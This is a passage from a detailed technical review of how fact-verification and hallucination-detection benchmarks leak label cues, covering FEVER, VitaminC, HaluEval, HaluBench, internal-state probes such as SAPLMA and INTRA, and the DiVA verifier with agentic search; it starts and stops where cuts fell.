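The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. A supported claim that contains "did not" therefore gets more weight. After reweighting, the share of "did not" claims with the refuted label dropped from 83% to 35%, close to the third that an even spread would give.

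This raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% for BERT and from 55.9% to 59.3% for ESIM. It also lowered accuracy on FEVER, by 1.6 points for BERT and 4.8 for ESIM, as expected if the phrases had been helping there. The gains are small even though the weights largely removed the strongest correlations between individual phrases and labels, so removing those correlations evidently does not teach a model to use the evidence.

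Training on examples where the evidence decides the label worked much better. Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned FEVER-trained models on about 700 symmetric pairs. BERT's accuracy on other symmetric pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%, partly because the 700 pairs include no "not enough information" cases. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for FEVER, reduced this loss, giving 85.1% on the symmetric pairs and 82.2% on FEVER. For RoBERTa, mixing the 700 pairs into the original training data raised symmetric accuracy from 78.3% to 87.0% without lowering accuracy on FEVER.

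*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its dataset, VitaminC, has over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs, most of them based on real edits to Wikipedia. One edit raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444 and changed almost nothing else. The old sentence refutes the claim that there had been more than 400 cases, and the new one supports it. Such pairs can test whether a classifier changes its verdict when the facts in the evidence change.

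A model trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in only 56% of contrastive cases, although it scored 95% on FEVER. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the share of changed verdicts to 86% and lowered the FEVER score by less than a point. Adding a large general inference dataset instead raised the share only to 62%, so more data alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the symmetric test set, adding VitaminC raised the model's accuracy from 81% to 92%.

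### When the second text is not evidence

On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, adding the second text made RoBERTa slightly or substantially worse. Thorne and Vlachos explain that this text is not evidence in FEVER's sense, which requires annotators to have confirmed that the text settles the claim. *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) pairs claims from 26 fact-checking websites with web pages found by search, so nobody has checked that those pages bear on the claim. Liar-Plus takes its second text from the fact-checkers' own articles, which exist only after somebody has checked the claim. The results therefore don't show that good evidence is useless. Thorne and Vlachos also think the claim-only cues in these datasets, whose claims come from real events, reflect political viewpoints rather than annotators' habits.

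Augenstein and colleagues reported significant gains from encoding the evidence in MultiFC. But Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested the missing third condition, in which a model receives the search results without the claim. They used MultiFC's claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. For evidence, they used the simplest form of one-shot retrieval, searching Google for each claim and taking the snippets from the top ten results, excluding the site that had checked the claim.

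On PolitiFact's six labels, BERT's macro F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight) was 0.28 with only the claim, 0.36 with only the snippets and 0.29 with both. The model scored highest with the snippets alone, even though it then had no claim to verify. Hansen and colleagues conclude that a claim's truth somehow influences what the search engine returns, and that models use this signal. They note that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could bring up the same results, in which case a model that reads only the results must get one of them wrong.

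Removing search snippets one by one barely changed the score of the BERT model that was given both the claim and the snippets, so it had mostly learned to ignore the evidence. Simpler models given both inputs lost accuracy quickly, so they did depend on the snippets, but they may not have compared them with the claim. Search results can introduce spurious cues too, so a gain in accuracy from adding them doesn't prove that the classifier is checking the claim against them.

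Stable verdicts are just as hard to interpret. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had the language model Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral texts about each claim, which a fact-checking system used to search for evidence. About half the evidence retrieved was unique to each perspective, yet the verdicts stayed much the same. The system may have correctly discounted the slant in the evidence, or it may have largely ignored the evidence. Changing whether the evidence supports the claim, as VitaminC does, would help distinguish these explanations.

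### Avoiding the cues, and failing to

Careful construction can remove most of the claim-only bias. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) built *FEVEROUS*, a successor to FEVER with 87,026 claims and evidence from both text and tables. During annotation, they monitored how strongly words in the claims were associated with the verdicts. They also dictated the verdict for one of the three claims written from each passage or table, split evenly between supported and refuted, because they noticed that annotators prefer to write true claims. A claim-only BERT reached an accuracy of 0.58 on FEVEROUS, against 0.56 for always choosing the most common label. In FEVER, the same comparison was 0.62 against 0.33. The baselines differ because only 5% of FEVEROUS claims lack enough information to be supported or refuted, but a two-point margin is still small.

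A claim's wording also predicts its verdict less well when nobody has to invent false claims. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) started from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, such as whether sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. Annotators turned each question into a statement, keeping as many of its words as possible, so the answer determined whether the statement was true or false. On the supported and refuted claims, a claim-only BERT scored 71.7%, compared with 68.6% for always choosing the most common label.

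Many researchers still use datasets with much stronger cues. One is ISOT, a corpus of 21,417 genuine news articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers trained on it routinely score above 98%. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that the subject field alone is enough for a perfect score, because real and fake articles share no subject labels. Removing that field, the Reuters tags and duplicate articles lowered a simple word-based classifier's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it to 0.926. The remaining signal is spread across the publishers' house styles. For example, "said" and weekday names indicate real articles, while "video" and "featured image" indicate fake ones.

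Verma then tested ISOT-trained classifiers on LIAR, a set of short political statements checked by PolitiFact. Their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, and none was as accurate as labelling every statement true. The classifiers included DistilBERT, a small pretrained model that had scored 0.999 on ISOT. Some of the drop may be due to length, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415.

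A test within ISOT avoids that problem. When Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.26 because it labelled almost everything fake. Part of the fall occurred because fake articles were much rarer in the new subjects. After correcting for that, DistilBERT's F1 was still only 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the word-based classifier. It had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects, so ordinary validation did not reveal this weakness.

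## HaluEval and similar benchmarks: hallucinations detected from wording

Human annotators wrote FEVER's false claims. Several popular benchmarks for hallucination detection instead use false answers written by a language model, and these answers can have a recognizable style.

For the question-answering part of *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions with known correct answers and had ChatGPT write two false answers to each, using two versions of the instructions. The prompt gave ChatGPT the question, the correct answer and a relevant passage, and described four ways to go wrong: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or draw a conclusion the passage doesn't support. ChatGPT then picked the more plausible of the two false answers.

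The best pairs this produces differ in little except the fact. For example, one question is about the political party of the man who opened a spa centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

In the original test, each model received one answer per question, chosen at random from the pair, and had to say whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time, and 76.8% when it was also given facts from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues suggested that models did poorly because the false answers looked so much like the true ones.

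Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, ranked 10,000 HaluEval answers by word count and got an AUROC of 0.970, because the correct answers are mostly short names and the false ones are mostly long sentences. For example, one question asks which city two skyscrapers are in, and the false answer is "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York." The prompt for the false answers limited ChatGPT to about five words more than the right answer, but it didn't require equal length, and ChatGPT evidently exceeded the limit at times.

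If true and false answers are equally common, an AUROC of $A$ guarantees that some cut-off classifies at least $1-\sqrt{(1-A)/2}$ of them correctly. At 0.970, that is about 88%. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies on HaluEval answers of 87.9% for GPT-4o and 88.4% for the paper's own 70-billion-parameter Lynx model, which was trained to detect hallucinations. Word counting has an advantage in this comparison, because finding the best cut-off takes labelled examples, whereas GPT-4o had none and Lynx wasn't trained on HaluEval. Both models may well have compared the answers with the passages, but their scores on this benchmark can't establish that, because counting words works about as well.

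### Removing the length cue

Ravi and colleagues used the 10,000 HaluEval answers as two thirds of a larger benchmark, HaluBench. Another 900 answers come from RAGTruth, a collection of language model outputs in which people marked the hallucinated words. The remaining 4,000 come from four datasets about finance, medicine and general reading comprehension. Half of these are original correct answers, and the other half are correct answers that GPT-4o changed as little as possible to make them wrong.

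These small changes can be hard to spot. In one passage about a football game, the Chiefs kick a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one, and the altered answer wrongly names the Rams as the team with the longest kick. People who checked 200 of the original and altered answers agreed 94% of the time with the labels, which record whether the passage supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

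Volodichev and colleagues removed the length cue by keeping equal numbers of true and false HaluEval answers at every word count, which left only 1,108 of the original 10,000. They then trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the answers, without the questions or passages, so it is equivalent to a claim-only baseline. They also trained classifiers on the hidden states of small language models that had read the passage, the question and the answer. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, with the 4-billion-parameter model in the last column.

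| Test answers | Word count | Words in the answer | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluBench, all lengths | 0.73 | 0.84 | not reported |
| HaluBench, length-matched | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues list the properties a good benchmark should have, find that no existing one has them all, and introduce a newer benchmark, TRIVIA+. Its answers reveal less about whether they are hallucinated than those in the unfiltered HaluBench, but they still reveal something.

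The hidden-state classifier beats the word-based one by 14 to 19 points on the three benchmarks where both have scores. This gap is consistent with the hidden-state classifier using the passage, but the classifier could also be detecting patterns of wording that a count of words and short phrases misses, since a language model represents style in much more detail. Running the same classifier without the passage would help distinguish these explanations.

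### Twenty-two detectors on six benchmarks

In May 2026, researchers tried to measure how much of the reported progress in hallucination detection came from the way benchmarks were built. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and four of them on 11 other open models. Many of the methods are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states.

In four of the six benchmarks (HaluEval, the medical benchmark MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal collection), the prompt contained answer text supplied by the benchmark. The team described the answers in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated.

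As a control, the team scored answers by their textual similarity to the reference answer, without using a language model's internal states. This reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal collection, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. For each method, the team then calculated

$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{method}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{text}}$$

and treated a gap of less than 0.05 as a sign that the method might be exploiting surface text.

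The control's serious weakness is that it uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector doesn't have. In HaluEval the correct answer *is* the reference, so comparing the two identifies correct answers almost by definition. The 0.98 therefore doesn't show that an answer's wording reveals its label to someone who sees only that answer. The word count does show this, because it needs no reference. The team was right about HaluEval, but Volodichev and colleagues provide better evidence.

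The 0.05 rule is also too strict on HaluEval. It would flag even a perfect detector, whose score of 1.00 would be only 0.02 above the control.

Most of the detectors evidently did not use the length cue, at least as the team ran them. On HaluEval, where word count alone scores 0.97, fifteen of the 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58. SAPLMA, a trained probe that reads a single layer, scored 0.54. Methods that scored as high as the word-count control may still have relied on something other than length.

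The team's most direct evidence about a detector comes from a probe it designed, which scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 on answers that the language model generated itself. A high score on the supplied answers is therefore a poor guide to how well this probe catches a model's own errors. The drop doesn't show which cue the probe relied on, because the generated answers differed from the supplied ones in their mistakes as well as their style, and they needed new labels.

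When a probe is trained on one benchmark and tested on another, a low score doesn't by itself show that the training failed to transfer. The team's probe scored 0.51 on RAGTruth after training on HaluEval, but in the same experiment it scored only 0.44 after training on RAGTruth itself. Since it did poorly even when trained on RAGTruth, the 0.51 is weak evidence that training on machine-written false answers fails to transfer to natural ones.

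### Detectors on freely generated answers

RAGTruth should be a fairer test, because nobody asked the models to make mistakes. Ravi and colleagues describe it as 18,000 responses from various language models. Of the 900 test responses they used, 160 contained hallucinations, a much lower rate than in HaluEval.

The May 2026 team reported that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and took this as the ceiling for detection on such answers. But their table shows scores from 0.39 to 0.78. The method that scored 0.78 measures how much a model's internal activations vary, and the team doesn't explain why they discount it. Two other tables give different scores, 0.55 and 0.89, for the same probe on MedHallu. The broad pattern may still hold, but the individual scores should be read with caution.

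Scores well above 0.57 are possible. Volodichev and colleagues got 0.86 to 0.87 on RAGTruth's question-answering responses using only hidden states, with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When they simply prompted a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to judge the answers, it reached 0.91.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups set different tasks. Volodichev and colleagues' detectors read the passage and the finished answer. The May 2026 team attributed its low scores to the methods having no answer text to exploit, which suggests that they had to predict an error without reading the answer. That is considerably harder than checking an answer against a passage. The May 2026 team also used less training data, with at most 400 examples for its probes on RAGTruth, compared with 3,921 for Volodichev and colleagues' classifiers.

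On HaluBench, the team's probe and SAPLMA both scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.77 for the text control. Both averaged 0.88 over all 12 models, and the team considered them the only consistently reliable probes it had tested.

The 0.91 is weak evidence that the probes detect natural errors, whichever answers the team used. The team described the answers as freely generated and labelled by an automated judge, but Ravi and colleagues didn't build HaluBench that way. If the team used the published answers, two thirds of them came from HaluEval and had its length cue, and most of the rest were correct answers or GPT-4o's alterations of them. The 0.91 is then less impressive, because a score of 0.84 is possible from the answer's words alone. If the team generated new answers to HaluBench's questions, the probes learned to predict the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

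Answer length remains a cue when models generate text freely. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that detectors using only answer length often matched or beat more sophisticated ones. In one experiment with the language model Mistral, incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones.

Length is partly a legitimate cue, because longer answers tend to make more claims. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with two claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with ten claims has about a 40% chance. A detector that gives longer answers lower scores will therefore be right more often, though it can't identify which claim is wrong.

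Another part may come from the labels. The Mistral labels came from a language model acting as judge, and such judges sometimes flag answers for adding true details, as Valjakka and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. If a judge does this often, it will label longer answers as hallucinated more often than they are, and a detector trained on those labels will learn the same bias.

Free generation can even make the question itself a cue, because a model gets some kinds of questions wrong more often than others. HaluEval's design removes this cue. Every question has one true and one false answer, and the test picks between them at random, so the question gives no information about the label. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that much of the reported success of hallucination detectors comes from information in the question, and that this success doesn't carry over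 to other domains or to practical use. A baseline given only the question would reveal a cue such as an obscure topic, but comparing the answer with a reference or matching answers by length would not.

### Adding "not" to the answers

A counterfactual test avoids some of these problems by editing the answers directly. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) had GPT-4o add one "not" to answers from HaluEval and two other datasets, which made true answers false and false answers true. They kept an example only if three more runs of GPT-4o all accepted both the negation and the new label, then checked every remaining example by hand. Four language models judged 400 of HaluEval's question-answering examples with and without the added "not".

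| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% | 27.8% |

Every label flips, so a model that ignored the added word would give the same verdict both times, and its new accuracy would be 100% minus its original accuracy. For Llama-3-8B, that would be 23.5%. Its actual score of 55.3% shows that it responded to the negation in many cases but didn't reliably account for how the negation changed the truth of the answer. Seo and colleagues also found that models tended to label negated statements as hallucinations, much as FEVER classifiers associated "did not" with refuted claims.

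Some of the lost accuracy may come from flaws in the test. If the question asks which highway leads to a road and the false answer is "U.S. Highway 70", adding "not" produces a true statement that doesn't answer the question. A model that rejects this statement is marked wrong, even though rejecting it is reasonable.

These were also general language models following a prompt, so any bias they have against "not" didn't come from training on HaluEval's labels. Giving the same pairs to a classifier trained on HaluEval would test the effect of that training directly. One extra word barely changes an answer's length, so a classifier that relied mainly on length would keep most of its verdicts and get most of the new labels wrong.

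## Detectors that rely on what the model already knows

A classifier without search can use facts its backbone stored during pretraining as well as wording, and recent models have stored many facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model received the article's text up to the point where a fact appears, and the fact counted as stored if the model then supplied it in more than half of eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

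A model can't always produce a fact it has stored. When Calderon and colleagues asked models plain questions, the models failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts unless they could reason first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages but could directly recall only 63% of those, compared with 85% of the stored facts from the most-viewed fifth.

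A verifier may not need to produce the fact, though, because the claim already contains a candidate answer. Most models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original text, such as asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) instead of where Oasis played its first gig. With multiple-choice answers, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, so models can recognize some answers they can't produce.

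In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found the same gap inside the models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors and similar facts, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of three open models to score the answers. They measured how often a right answer outscored a wrong answer to the same question, so the classifier couldn't use a topic's obscurity as a cue. On average the classifier did 40% better than the models' own output probabilities, though the gain was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

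These results are a serious objection to the idea that a classifier without evidence has only cues to go on.

### Reading truth from internal states

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, the probe that much later work uses as a baseline, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a language model has to represent whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. For example, a text is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception.

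To score a statement, SAPLMA feeds it to a language model and records the 4,096 activations of one layer at the last token. A small network with three hidden layers then turns those numbers into a probability that the statement is true. Training changes only the small network.

Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For five of the topics, they filled in templates from tables and made false statements by taking a value from the wrong row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the detector on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% with the language model OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, using the best layer of each.

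The same small network reached only 54% when it read BERT's representations of the sentences. If wording gave away the labels across topics, the network should have done better with BERT. The probe also measured more than sentence probability. OPT assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", but the probe scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

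SAPLMA did worse on 245 sentences that OPT generated. Its best accuracy was 64%, or 71% with a threshold tuned on some of those sentences.

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original results almost exactly but criticized the dataset. Its templates are rigid, and many of its false statements are absurd ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion"). Some properties have only a few possible values, such as solid, liquid or gas, which makes those statements easier to judge. The dataset also doesn't account for whether the language model knows each fact.

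A harder version of the test used only facts the model seemed to know, paired with false values that it found about as plausible as the true one. The Llama probe's average accuracy over the five template topics fell from 83% to 74%. It fell furthest on animals, from 79% to 58%, though that test had only 116 sentences.

They then had each language model answer each trivia question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers were right only about 59% of the time with Llama's best layer. This is a severe test because it leaves out the questions the model reliably gets right. The 59% therefore shows that probes do poorly on half-known facts, but it underestimates their accuracy on everyday claims.

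### Fact-checking without retrieval

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues) tests stored knowledge on a much wider range of claims. Each detector receives a single short claim, without the question that prompted it or any surrounding text, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The paper compares 18 methods on nine datasets, using three open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Some methods use the probabilities a model assigns to the claim's words, some prompt the model for a verdict, and others are probes.

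The best method on average was their own probe, INTRA, which reads every token of the claim at several layers. At each layer $l$, it takes a weighted average of the tokens' hidden states, with learned weights, and a linear classifier turns this average into a probability $p_l$. The final score for a claim $y$ is

$$\mathrm{INTRA}(y)=\sum_{l}\beta_l\,q(p_l)+b,$$

where $q$ puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale, and a regression on a separate part of the training data sets $\beta_l$ and $b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sum runs over the middle layers, 11 to 22. Using layer 16 alone lowered the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.74.

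INTRA's training claims came from PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. Llama answered the questions, and a larger model turned the answers into statements. No entity or question template appeared in both the training and test claims. The other eight datasets were used only for testing.

The table gives AUROC for INTRA on Llama, Llama prompted for a verdict with and without search, and GPT-4.1 prompted without search. The search was a single retrieval of five Google snippets. The averages also include Cities, a template dataset on which all four methods scored at least 0.98.

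| Test claims | INTRA | Llama, no search | Llama, with search | GPT-4.1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| WildHallucinations (rare topics) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| UHead (written by Mistral) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Common Claims (written by GPT-3) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Companies (templates) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| CounterFact (templates) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
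| AVeriTeC (human claims) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| X-Fact (25 languages) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Average of nine | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

With Llama, INTRA matched the search baseline on average, but it didn't with the other two models. Across all three, INTRA averaged 0.73 and search averaged 0.78. INTRA was faster, taking 56 milliseconds per claim while search took 950 in a timing test with one of the other two models.

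The search baseline was also weak. Adding snippets raised Llama's score only on AVeriTeC and X-Fact, and left it unchanged or slightly lower on the other seven datasets. Fact-checkers had already examined the claims in AVeriTeC and X-Fact, so some snippets may have included the published verdict. Refusals may also explain part of the gain on X-Fact, since prompting without search led to refusals or similar responses on up to 58% of non-English inputs.

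INTRA scored 0.89 on PopQA's rare facts, beating GPT-4.1, but Llama 3.1 8B is unlikely to know more rare facts than GPT-4.1 does. The PopQA claims are Llama's own answers, so its internal states may indicate when it was guessing, and INTRA had been trained on claims generated in the same way. SAPLMA, retrained on the same data, also scored 0.89 on PopQA but only 0.68 on WildHallucinations and 0.61 on CounterFact. INTRA does seem to use more than an entity's popularity, because it was the best method within each of five popularity groups.

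INTRA scored lower on claims from unfamiliar sources, with 0.66 on claims written by Mistral and 0.67 on AVeriTeC. On X-Fact, it was only slightly better than chance. Only five languages had enough claims for separate results, and four different methods each came first in at least one, so there was no obvious best choice for other languages.

GPT-4.1's average of 0.84 without search suggests that a larger model's memory goes considerably further, but it still scored only 0.63 on X-Fact.

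### Errors that look like correct recall

A probe may detect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of Barack Obama, since text about him often mentions Chicago. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct, but it can also use it to wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. The internal process is much the same in both cases. It is different when the model guesses that Brenda Johnston, a person it has learned nothing about, was born in Portland.

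To test this idea, they had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual prompts and sorted its wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-word probabilities shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows the AUROC of detectors trained and tested on equal numbers of correct answers and errors of one kind.

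| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The same problem appeared when Llama was trained to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts that led to such errors, but also 29.5% of prompts it had previously answered correctly. After training on 1,000 associated errors, it refused only 33% of new prompts that led to associated errors.

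Part of this contrast comes from the labelling rule, which defines unassociated errors by their weak dependence on the subject. A probe can therefore separate them from most correct answers by detecting that dependence. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, and found the same pattern when they corrupted other parts of the computation. But the rule doesn't explain why the probes did so poorly on associated errors. If the hidden states carried a strong, separate signal of truth, a probe trained on 1,000 examples of each kind should have found it.

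Associated errors, the kind that probes miss, are mostly a problem with well-known subjects. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated.

All of these measurements come from a model completing a prompt, whereas a factuality classifier reads a finished claim. Judging a finished claim may be easier, since models can recognize some answers they can't recall. The experiments don't test whether a probe that reads "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" would do better than 0.69.

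### When names often appear together

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created false associations. They invented 20,000 people and trained small language models on the profiles of half of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace, and otherwise the attribute was random. The detectors then had to distinguish answers about people in the training data from answers about nonexistent people, whom the researchers created by changing middle names. As $\rho$ rose to 0.9, detectors based on word probabilities, attention and hidden states all got much worse.

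High confidence is statistically reasonable here, because at $\rho=0.9$ the surname would give the right birthplace for at least 90% of new people from the same population. But the model has no information about this particular person, and the test counts every answer about a nonexistent person as a hallucination.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified type of model. In one region of its inputs, a pattern predicts a label of +1 or −1 correctly 99% of the time, and in another region the two labels are equally likely. Where the pattern favors +1, the average label is $0.99-0.01=0.98$. Under certain technical conditions, a model that fits all its training data and still generalizes well outputs values close to 0.98 or −0.98 for new examples in the patterned region, and close to 0 in the other. A detector that flags outputs near zero will therefore miss the errors that follow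 the pattern. The same tendency pushes a classifier's score toward the share of true statements among those it can't tell apart.

For real models, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the entities in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. For entities $a$ and $b$, the measure is

$$J(a,b)=\frac{\text{number of articles that mention both}}{\text{number of articles that mention either}}.$$

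They divided the questions into five groups by this measure. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all became more confident and more consistent as co-occurrence increased. The researchers also ran detectors, including linear probes, on the two smaller models. The detectors got steadily worse from the group with the lowest co-occurrence to the group with the highest, where most were barely above chance.

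In one example, when asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which was correct. The phrase "computer scientist" has a co-occurrence score of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one.

Co-occurrence is only a rough proxy for a false association, because the entities in true facts often appear together too. The synthetic experiment is better evidence that associations cause the problem, because the researchers controlled the association directly. The Wikipedia result makes it plausible that the same thing happens in larger models, although nobody has run a comparable test of the probes on a model the size of GPT-5.

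### Bad labels and bad memories

If a probe rates "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" as true, it may have learned a cue from its training labels, such as that short, plain statements are usually true. Or its backbone may have learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago in pretraining, in which case the probe reads the internal state accurately and is still wrong. Retraining the probe on data where short statements are as often false as true would help distinguish these explanations. If the verdict changes, the labels were probably responsible. If it doesn't, and the backbone also answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born, the association probably comes from pretraining.

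Better training data can remove a cue that comes from the labels. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists answer length, features of the question and correlations within a dataset as known problems in training probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a test for spurious cues in which the prompt contains examples where a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, making another wrong answer more likely than a right one. A probe that had learned to recognize likely text instead of true text should fail this test. Adding search does not reliably remove a cue learned from labels, since the FEVER classifiers often gave verdicts that didn't follow their evidence.

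Rebalancing the labels helps much less with a false association from pretraining, because the true and false statements produce similar internal states. Even when Cheang and colleagues trained probes on these errors, the best reached only 0.69. They recommend external checks such as retrieval-based verifiers. Search can supply Obama's actual birthplace, which helps if the judge follows the evidence over the association. Written reasoning may also help if the model has stored the right fact. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning models couldn't recall directly. A probe that reads a claim in one pass can't use written reasoning this way.

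### Which claims memory can settle

A model's memory is most likely to be enough for judging a stable fact that appears often in the training text, in a language the model knows well, and that takes a single step to check. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models caught a larger share of false sentences where they knew more of the correct answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes generalize significantly worse when judging a statement requires even a few steps of computation. Memory doesn't cover events after the model's training.

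A model is more likely to have stored a fact about a famous person, but it has also stored more associations that can suggest a wrong answer, so a subject's popularity alone doesn't show that the model's memory is reliable. Memory works best when the subject is familiar and no other plausible answer has a stronger link to it. "Paris is the capital of France" meets both conditions and "Obama was born in Chicago" meets only the first, but a probe may give both claims high scores.

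A developer who searches for evidence only on low-scoring claims will therefore save time on easy facts but miss some false claims that score high. This may be acceptable for sorting a large batch of claims, but it is a poor policy when a single false date or name could do harm.

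## DiVA: the same classifier with and without agentic search

The most direct test of how much search helps a factuality classifier is DiVA (Agentic Discriminative Verifier), which Huang and colleagues released in January 2026. They trained one classifier on pairs of better and worse answers and another on the same kind of pairs with agentic search results added, then compared the two on a new benchmark.

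### How DiVA scores an answer

In one DiVA example, the question is who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded, and the answer to check is "Barack Obama".

A language model first runs an agentic search. Before each query, it identifies what information is still missing. It can query Google, which returns ten snippets, or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which returns three passages. In this case, one search finds that Citibank dates from 1812, and the next finds that Obama was president from 2009 to 2017, after which the model stops searching.

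The model then compresses the search record into a short list of useful facts, followed by its reasoning about the answer. Here the reasoning is that Obama can't have been president in 1812.

Finally, a version of the model with a regression head takes the question, the answer and the compressed record as input and outputs a number, which is 0.19 for Obama.

Huang and colleagues trained only this last part, the scorer. The search relies on the language model's existing abilities, whereas *EAVer* (2026) describes a verifier that is also trained to search.

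The search prompt lists all the candidate answers together, so the agent can compare them. The classifier without search receives one answer at a time, which puts it at a further disadvantage.

### Training on pairs of answers

Giving an answer an absolute factuality score is hard, but it is easier to say which of two answers is more factual. The scorer therefore learns from pairs, using a margin ranking loss:

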